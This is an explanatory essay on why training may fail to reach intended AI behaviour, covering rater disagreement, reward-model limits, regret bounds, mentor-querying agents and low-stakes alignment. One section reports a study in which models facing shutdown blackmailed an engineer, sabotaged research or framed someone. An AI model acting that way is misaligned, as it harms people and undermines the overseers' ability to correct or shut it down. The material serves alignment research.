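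The team's second source was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests for harmfulness. It includes three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. The same person's ratings of such a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. The paper's headline figure of 36% also counts pairs that do differ in harm. When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests.

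### Labels that no class can fit

Suppose 70 of 100 people want a neutral answer to some question and the other 30 want a clear position. Any fixed answer disappoints at least 30 of them, and a model that gave the neutral answer with 70% probability would disappoint 42 on average. Enlarging the hypothesis class from thresholds to intervals ended the mistakes on the numbers from 1 to 16, but here even the class of all possible rules contains none that disappoints fewer than 30 people.

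The developer can instead add information about who is asking to the input, so that the same question from two people becomes two different inputs, each with its own correct answer. This only helps if the input includes enough about the person. In the *PluriHarms* data, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained less than 7% of the variation in ratings, although much of that variation came from differences between the requests. Information about the person also doesn't help when someone gives the same reply 10 points one day and 100 the next.

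Developers usually turn comparisons into training through a *reward model*, a second network that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

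If 70% of raters prefer answer A, the best fit is a score difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A language model that only maximizes the score then always gives answer A, as it would if everyone had preferred it. Reward models can also fail to reflect how divided people are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a leading reward model on pairs that most raters had called a tie. It gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% on pairs where the raters agreed on a winner.

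With three answers, there may be no scores that put even the majority's preferences in the right order. Take three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but no score can match all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than B, higher for B than C, and higher for C than A. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, however much data is collected.

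This pattern is a *Condorcet cycle*. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent people's preferences only if those preferences contain no such cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of possible answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that some newer training methods don't use a single score for this reason.

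A developer who replaced the current answer whenever most people preferred another would never finish, moving from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Two thirds of the people would prefer each new answer to the last. The developer could end this by declaring any of the three answers acceptable, which would make the target consistent again but leave a majority that would have preferred something else.

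### Why a list of patches always fits some network

Now suppose the requirements are consistent. A large enough network can fit any finite list of corrections in which no input has two different labels. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017) gives a simple construction for n inputs of d numbers each:

- A weighted sum turns each input into a single number. Almost any weights will give different inputs different results.
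- The network then needs a function of that one number with the right value at n points. Each hidden unit outputs zero up to some point and rises in a straight line after it, so each unit lets the function change direction once. With n units, it can pass through all n points.

This takes 2n + d weights. A million corrections on inputs of 1,000 numbers would take about two million weights, far fewer than a current language model has. The same paper reports that an ordinary image classifier learned random labels for the CIFAR-10 training images without error.

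Therefore, no finite list of patches can prove that networks in general cannot reach the intended behavior. For the specification f(x) > x, every finite set of inputs likewise had a constant that fit it, although every constant was wrong for some input. A developer who has just made the thousandth patch work knows only that the network can represent those thousand answers.

A network of fixed size can represent only a limited number of behaviors. A billion weights of 16 bits each have at most 2^(16 billion) settings, so no setting fits some labelings of 16 billion and one inputs. If some setting matched the target, the halving algorithm would make at most 16 billion mistakes. At one correction per second, that many mistakes could take about 500 years to correct.

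Lower mistake bounds need further assumptions. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* proves that for networks whose units output only a sign, any learner's mistakes can grow exponentially with the number of input values, even when some network gets every answer right. The bound drops sharply, to about (1.5/γ)^(k+2), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the target depends on only k combinations of the input values and every input lies at least γ from the dividing line of each first-layer unit. For k = 3 and γ = 0.1, that is roughly 760,000 mistakes.

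### Concepts too hard for the model

Fitting a finite list is easier than computing a rule on inputs of every length. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a text in a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps it can take doesn't grow with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that this limits a single pass to a rather weak class of computations. If a common conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size in one pass.

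Much of this limit disappears when the model writes out intermediate steps, because each new token gives it another pass through the network. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can compute anything an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may also grow polynomially with input length. The limits also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a larger network that handles every text up to some maximum length.

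No program can meet some requirements. Suppose a coding assistant must approve every program that will never delete the user's files and reject every program that will. This is as hard as the halting problem. The requirement becomes easy to meet if the assistant may decline to judge, but then an assistant that always declines also meets it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calculate what a weak class costs when the model has to answer. They connect writing a correct answer with the task of classifying a given answer as valid or invalid. A model can do the second task by checking whether the answer's probability is above some level. If every classifier obtained from the class in this way is often wrong, every model in the class must also make mistakes when it writes. For questions with one correct answer and at least C possible answers,

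$$\text{error rate} \ge 2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\text{opt},$$

where opt is the error rate of the best such classifier, on a mixture of half correct and half randomly chosen wrong answers.

The paper's example is a model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model writes "her" with the same probability q after each. It is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first and q on the second, or half the time on average. The formula gives the same figure, since C is 2 and the best classifier is also wrong half the time. More training examples can't lower this error, but a model that reads the whole sentence can tell the two prompts apart.

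Kalai and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which the class is rich enough but the trained model still fits poorly. The two can look alike from the outside. In their tests, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that wrote out its reasoning counted them reliably.

### Parity, which training rarely finds

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives weights for a transformer that computes parity on strings of any length, so the class of transformers contains this target. But transformers trained on examples rarely learn to compute parity for long strings.

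Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why parity is hard for transformers to learn in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the output has to depend strongly on every bit. They prove that for long inputs, transformers with such outputs sit at isolated points among the possible weight settings, where a small change to the weights spoils the result. Training adjusts the weights in small steps and is far more likely to end at a setting where the output depends on few bits.

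A hypothesis can also be nearly right in form and still have the same error rate as random guessing. Suppose the target is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 bits, and the hypothesis is the parity of the same subset with one extra bit added. The two agree when the extra bit is 0 and disagree when it is 1, so on random inputs the hypothesis is wrong half the time.

A learner that uses algebra makes at most 100 mistakes on the same problem. It treats every correction as an equation about which bits are in the subset. If a new input is a combination of earlier ones, the learner can work out the label. Otherwise it may have to guess, but the correct label then gives it an independent equation, and there can be only 100 of those. The class and the corrections are the same as before, so only the search method accounts for the difference.

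Parity becomes easy to learn if the model goes through the string bit by bit and writes down whether the number of 1s so far is odd, because each step then depends only on the previous result and the next bit. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves for a simplified transformer that training on these intermediate results can succeed in a single update. Training on final answers alone can take an enormous number of updates. A developer who corrects only the final answer may therefore be leaving out the intermediate results the model needs to learn the intended behavior.

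### Answers that a model can give but seldom does

Changing the prompt can show that a network is capable of a behavior it rarely produces. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about which answers they preferred to everyday requests, and compared the results with answers from 21 language models. People within each country differed widely in how traditional or secular they wanted the answers to be, and in how much they valued security relative to self-expression. The models' answers in English clustered in one corner of this range and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

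When the team drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of these sets contained an answer with traditional values. The figure rose to 60% when they asked for four answers that represented diverse values, so the models could evidently already write answers with traditional values.

It is hard to train a model to give rare answers because developers usually ask people to choose among answers the model produced. If none of those answers is what a person wants, developers can't learn what they want from the choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four common training methods largely failed to teach these values from ordinary sets of answers, but did much better with the diverse sets.

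### Training on the test and training on reasons

The clearest comparison of training methods for intended behavior is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It studied a failure in which models placed in fictional dilemmas did serious harm to reach a goal. In one scenario, an AI reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. In the other two scenarios in the main test, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

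The obvious correction was to train on similar dilemmas. The team had Claude generate tens of thousands of them, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model didn't take the harmful option. Next they tried responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and finally a quite different set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice.

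| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmless responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses with ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but not the results of separate automated audits for misbehavior in other situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. The quality of the advice was essential. To produce it, a model drafted a response and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

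In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents persisted in experiments where reinforcement learning followed.

All the versions in the table started from the same network, so its class contained settings that did better in the audits than those the search reached by training on similar dilemmas. A lack of better settings therefore can't explain the poor audit results. But if every kind of training had failed, a good setting might still have existed, as it does for parity.

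The version space offers one way to understand the difference. Many settings of the weights avoid blackmail in 10,000 similar stories but can behave very differently elsewhere. Training on those stories does little to favor one of these settings over another. Training on answers that include reasons may exclude more of them, because a model that has only learned to recognize the story would have trouble writing the reasons. This would resemble the effect of intermediate results on parity. This explanation is a conjecture, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work so well.

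The team also attributes the original failure to training. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own using software tools. They think the model fell back in this unfamiliar setting on what it had learned from existing texts, including science fiction about hostile AIs. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The same weights could therefore already produce better behavior, but whether they did depended on an irrelevant detail of the input.

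None of this shows that any setting behaves as intended on every input. Even a test with no failures can miss rare ones. If a model misbehaves in 0.3% of situations, it has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 random trials without a failure. The audits cover a wider range of situations than the test, but still a finite one, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior that their evaluations miss. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that the class isn't to blame for this particular failure, but they don't show whether the class contains the whole target.

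### Assuming that the model can give the safe answer

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, apply Littlestone's theory directly to language models. In their framework, each hypothesis is a possible answer, and a subclass contains the safe ones. The learner goes through the answer one token at a time and predicts whether each belongs. They assume the realizable setting, in which the model can generate the safe answer "because it was trained to do so".

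That reason isn't sufficient. Rosenblatt's rule trains a perceptron on XOR just as it does on OR, but no setting of the weights computes XOR. Even when a good setting exists, training may not reach it, as parity shows. The assumption takes for granted that a safe answer exists, that the network can represent it and that training has made it available.

Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can predict how many mistakes a model will make, because Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that the Littlestone dimension is hard even to approximate. But that proof concerns the hardest hypothesis classes, and a cruder limit is still easy to calculate. If one of a million safe answers is the target, the halving algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, which is the base-2 logarithm of a million, rounded down.

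Another problem is that their worked example assigns a mistake bound of 13 to a short safe sentence because the sentence corresponds to a path of 13 steps through a tree. The length of one sentence doesn't determine the dimension of a class. A class needs at least 2¹³, or 8,192, members to shatter a tree of depth 13, and a class containing only that sentence would have dimension zero.

The learner in the framework also gets feedback after every token on whether its prediction was right. A deployed model normally gets none while it writes, so a bound on these mistakes doesn't limit the number of unsafe answers users see. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that if mistakes are unpredictable, learning with low regret may become more fundamental. Regret bounds still hold when the safe answer is missing from the class, but the best available answer may then be unsafe.

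## Low regret when a single mistake cannot be undone

A regret bound counts every mistake equally, whether the learner misspells a word or deletes a hospital's records. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best hypothesis makes, so a mistake they both make adds nothing to regret, however serious it is.

Suppose that one input in a million is catastrophic to get wrong, and that the best of 1,000 hypotheses gets only that input wrong. Over 100 million rounds, following this hypothesis would cause about 100 disasters. Exponential weights would make at most about 144 mistakes on average, so its regret would be less than one mistake per two million rounds and still falling. But a learner that follows the best hypothesis would have a 63% chance of causing a disaster within the first million rounds and a 95% chance within three million.

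Realizability doesn't remove the danger. Halving makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 hypotheses, but any of the nine could be the disaster.

Giving serious mistakes more weight helps if some hypothesis avoids them. Suppose hypothesis A is wrong only on the dangerous input, while B gets that input right but is wrong on 2% of the others. If the dangerous input appears about once in a million rounds, A makes about one mistake in that time and B about 20,000, so a learner that counts mistakes favors A. If a disaster is as bad as a million ordinary mistakes, B is far better. But a learner that doesn't know at the start which hypothesis avoids disasters may have to find out by having them. With 1,000 hypotheses and losses rescaled so that a disaster counts as 1, the bound for exponential weights still allows ln 1,000, or about 6.9, disasters on average, even if one hypothesis is perfect.

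### Traps

In the prediction problems so far, a mistake hurt the learner only in the round where it happened. An agent that acts in the world can also make a mistake that ruins every later round.

Take two environments that look identical at the start. In the first, going left earns a reward of 1 in each of T rounds and going right earns nothing, whatever the agent does afterwards. In the second, the directions are reversed. The agent has no information before its first move, so it goes left with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret is

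$$(1-p)\,T \ \text{ in the first environment and } \ p\,T \ \text{ in the second.}$$

These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. No agent can have sublinear regret in both environments, even if its hypothesis class contains both and nothing else. (Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve this problem either.)

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They point out that it doesn't show up under some definitions of regret, which compare the agent with a better policy only in the situations the agent reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, all actions are equally bad, so it has no further regret. Other guarantees assume that someone periodically resets the agent, or that it can get from any situation to any other.

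### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it if it can ask someone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that may ask a mentor what to do in the current situation. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action y on input x. Multiplying these probabilities over all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

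$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where π^m is the mentor's policy.

The aim is for the agent's total extra risk over T rounds to approach zero as T grows, which is much harder than making the average approach zero. If the extra risk is 1/√T per round, the average approaches zero as T grows. But when T is 10,000, the extra risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving every round is about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

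The agent never observes the probabilities μ_t, only the mentor's actions when it asks. The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. The class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are random enough that they can't concentrate on a few points.
- Advice carries over to similar inputs. If the mentor recommended an action for an input at distance r, taking that action now changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L·r, compared with the mentor's action for the current input. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.
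- The agent can measure how far a new input is from those it has asked about.

The mentor needn't be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the agent nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may too.

The agent runs a version of exponential weights over policies. It occasionally queries the mentor at random and uses the answers to update the weights. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest input for which the mentor recommended that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help.

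For inputs described by n numbers, and ignoring constants and logarithms, exponential weights keeps the number of mistakes over T rounds to about T^(1/(2n+1)). The distance rule keeps the extra risk of each mistake to about T^(−2/(2n+1)), so the total extra risk is about T^(−1/(2n+1)). The agent asks roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions. With one number per input and a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes with an extra risk of about 1 in 10,000 each, or 1% in total.

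| Numbers per input | Extra risk over 10⁶ rounds | Share of rounds with a question | Extra risk over 10¹² rounds | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 27% | 52% |

The risk is lower for longer runs because an agent planning for more rounds requires inputs to be more familiar before it acts without help. Even over a trillion rounds, the agent needs help about half the time when each input has ten numbers, and a photograph contains thousands.

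### When questions are not enough

Without a restriction on the mentor's policy, asking the mentor can fail almost completely. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. Local generalization holds, but an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

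If the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds and there are about 31,600 sections, it never asks about at least 96% of them. In those sections, it takes the wrong action about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 126,000. The agent takes about 484,000 wrong actions, so it has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. With 10,000 questions over 100 million rounds and a million sections, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 240,000.

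Plaut and colleagues prove in general that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value. The proof needs more and more sections as T grows, so no class of finite VC dimension contains all the mentors it uses.

Local generalization is necessary too. Suppose the mentor chooses action 1 only inside one of the 31,600 sections, and any wrong action is fatal. This policy belongs to the class of intervals, which is easy to learn from random inputs when a few mistakes are harmless. But with 1,000 questions, the learner has at most about a 3% chance of finding the right section, and about 32 of the million inputs will fall inside it.

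### Environments with no way back

An agent could avoid many catastrophes by doing nothing useful. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore also require the agent to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, in environments where actions can have permanent effects. They compare the agent and the mentor on separate runs from the same starting point, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has regret close to T.

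The proof has three steps:

1. Take an online learner that makes few mistakes when it sees every correct action, and let it see the mentor's action only in randomly chosen rounds. If it sees one in ten, its mistake bound becomes about ten times as large.
2. Add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from each mistake.
3. Treat any departure from the course the mentor would have taken as a catastrophe. If the total probability of a departure is δ, the agent loses at most about δT in reward, even if every departure leads to Hell.

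Both the regret and the number of questions are then of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, each is about 31,600, or 3% of the rounds, if every input is one number, and about 53% of the rounds if every input is ten numbers.

This doesn't contradict the result for two identical-looking environments, because the agent can ask the mentor before its first move. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't ready for practical use. Their agent must measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains an open problem.

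### A mentor outside the class

The ordinary regret bounds of order √T are too weak for the last step of this proof, so the 2025 paper assumes realizability, meaning that the class contains the mentor's exact policy, though not necessarily the best policy. Asking for help changes which policy the class must contain, but the proof still does not cover a target outside the class.

Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds. For a million rounds in which each input is a single number, the 2024 method allowed an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 per mistake. There may be 10,000 mistakes instead of about 100, so the limit on the total extra risk is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Over a trillion rounds, the limit is above 100%. The actual risk may be much lower, since many disagreements could be harmless or occur where the agent asks the mentor anyway.

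A learner can sometimes manage without exponential weights over a class. For inputs on a line, Plaut and colleagues give a method that only requires the mentor's policy to consist of at most K segments with one action each. The agent divides the line into short pieces, asks once in each piece it visits and repeats that answer throughout the piece. If it uses a piece often enough, it splits the piece in half and asks again where necessary. With initial pieces of length 1/g, the regret is at most

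$$\frac{2LKT}{g^2}.$$

The interval from 5 to 12 has three segments, counting the zeros on both sides. If a mentor has three segments on inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and there are a million rounds, then setting g = 10,000 keeps the regret to at most 6%, and the agent asks at most 50,000 questions. With g = 100,000, the regret falls to at most 0.06%, but the agent may need half a million questions. The agent doesn't need to know K, but the bound is useless if the mentor switches actions too often.

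*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for a learner that buys answers from experts and learns to correct them. The bound counts bad buying decisions and errors made during that learning. It allows for a misspecified model, but it limits total loss rather than the damage from any single answer.

### Abstaining

If nobody is available to ask, an agent may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models this choice. Abstaining earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The agent learns the result only if it acts.

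Some caution is necessary in this model. If inputs can be extremely unfamiliar, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and each action earns 1 in one possible world and loses 999 in another. An agent that always abstains forgoes a total reward of 1,000 in the first world, while one that acts even once loses 999 in the second. Liaw and Plaut prove that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret when such extremes grow with the number of rounds, T. When inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, their cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret, provided that similar inputs have similar rewards and that acting is beneficial on the most familiar input.

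Abstaining can also make a hypothesis class realizable in a limited sense. If the class includes a rule that always abstains, that rule never makes a mistake, whatever the target is. But a rule that avoids every mistake may leave most inputs unanswered. Suppose again that the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 16 and the target is the interval from 5 to 12, but now thresholds can have a gap, so that a rule outputs 0 below the gap, abstains inside it and outputs 1 above it. The error-free rule that abstains least outputs 0 from 1 to 4 and abstains on everything else, so it answers only a quarter of the inputs. The ordinary threshold at 5 answers all of them and gets three quarters right.

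A learner also has to find such a rule. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that see the correct label only when they abstain. For any μ above 0 and up to 1, a learner can make at most T^μ mistakes over T rounds while abstaining about T^(1−μ) more times than the best error-free rule. The paper also shows that this dependence on T is the best possible. Over a million rounds, a learner could make 1,000 mistakes with about 1,000 extra abstentions, or ten mistakes with about 100,000. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a lower bound of the same form for a setting where an adversary mixes corrupted inputs with ordinary ones.

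Even in the realizable setting, a learner allowed no mistakes may have to abstain far more often than one allowed a single mistake. In the example with one special input among 1,000, a learner allowed one mistake can predict 0 until it makes that mistake, and it never has to abstain. A learner allowed none may have to abstain on 999 inputs before it knows which one is special, even if it sees the label after every abstention. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a dimension that measures this trade-off for any class, and also gives bounds for the non-realizable case.

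If the learner can tolerate mistakes, abstaining can greatly reduce regret. *Exploiting the Surrogate Gap in Online Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves that regret has a limit that doesn't grow with T if abstaining always counts as less than half a mistake. If coin tosses determine the labels and abstaining counts as 0.4 of a mistake, a learner that abstains loses 0.4 per round, while every expert loses 0.5 on average, so coin tosses no longer force regret of order √T. But the limit covers only the learner's loss beyond the best expert's own mistakes.

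All these results assume that abstaining is safe. A surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do as much harm as one that makes a wrong cut.

### The case for regret when stakes are low

Paul Christiano argues in *low stakes alignment* that a regret-style guarantee is enough if no small group of decisions matters much. Developers can then train the system on the decisions it actually faces. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes large. This works only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources from people.

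The argument compares the system with an *aligned* model, one that makes the decisions its developers would want. Imagine that the system makes the first t decisions and the aligned model makes all the rest. Letting the system make one more decision changes the expected outcome by the effect of that decision alone. Adding up these changes over all T decisions gives the system's total shortfall. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if the aligned model takes over afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions before new data can affect the system. The goal is a total shortfall of order

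$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

If the total value at stake is ρT, the shortfall is at most k/√T of it, ignoring constants. With a delay k of 1,000 decisions, the bound guarantees nothing over a million decisions but limits the shortfall to about 1% over ten billion. In the Heaven or Hell example, the first decision alone can lose T, so ρ is T and the bound is larger than everything at stake.

Standard training by small steps has a √T regret guarantee if the loss is convex, roughly meaning that it has no dips where training can get stuck. Neural network losses aren't convex, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument for them. He expects training to do about as well as the best model it can learn, and argues that any good alignment method must in any case make an aligned model nearly as easy to find as an unaligned one.

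That is an assumption about what training can achieve, much like realizability. If the best learnable model makes a mistake with a loss of ρ in 1% of decisions, its shortfall over a million decisions is 10,000ρ, ten times the bound of ρ√T when k is 1. Low stakes make each mistake tolerable, but the total can still be large. Low regret against the best learnable model also doesn't show that deploying it is better than leaving the decisions to people.

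### Stakes that are high or hard to recognize

One objection is that many of the most serious AI risks involve abrupt, irreversible harm, which the low-stakes assumption rules out. Christiano replies that low-stakes alignment is one part of the problem and avoiding catastrophes is the other, and that the low-stakes part is easier to define and solving it would be real progress. Christiano also expects a good training objective to help with catastrophes, because it would probably have to use the information the model has, including whether the model is behaving treacherously. This is a reasonable way to divide research, but it doesn't justify relying on a regret bound for a system that can do irreversible damage.

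Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still make things much worse if people didn't understand what the steps were leading to. Retraining wouldn't prevent this, because people can't correct a bad step they don't recognize.

A developer may also misjudge which decisions have high stakes. An undated set of notes, *low vs high stakes alignment*, considers a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none of them harmful alone. By Christiano's definition, meeting the first 99 does almost no damage, because an aligned model that took over at that point would never meet the last one. The stakes are still high, because meeting the hundredth does all the damage, and someone who reviewed the first 99 one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The notes suggest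 treating each precondition as harmful in itself. If each counted as a hundredth of the damage, training could start correcting the system after the first, but the developer would have to know what the preconditions were.
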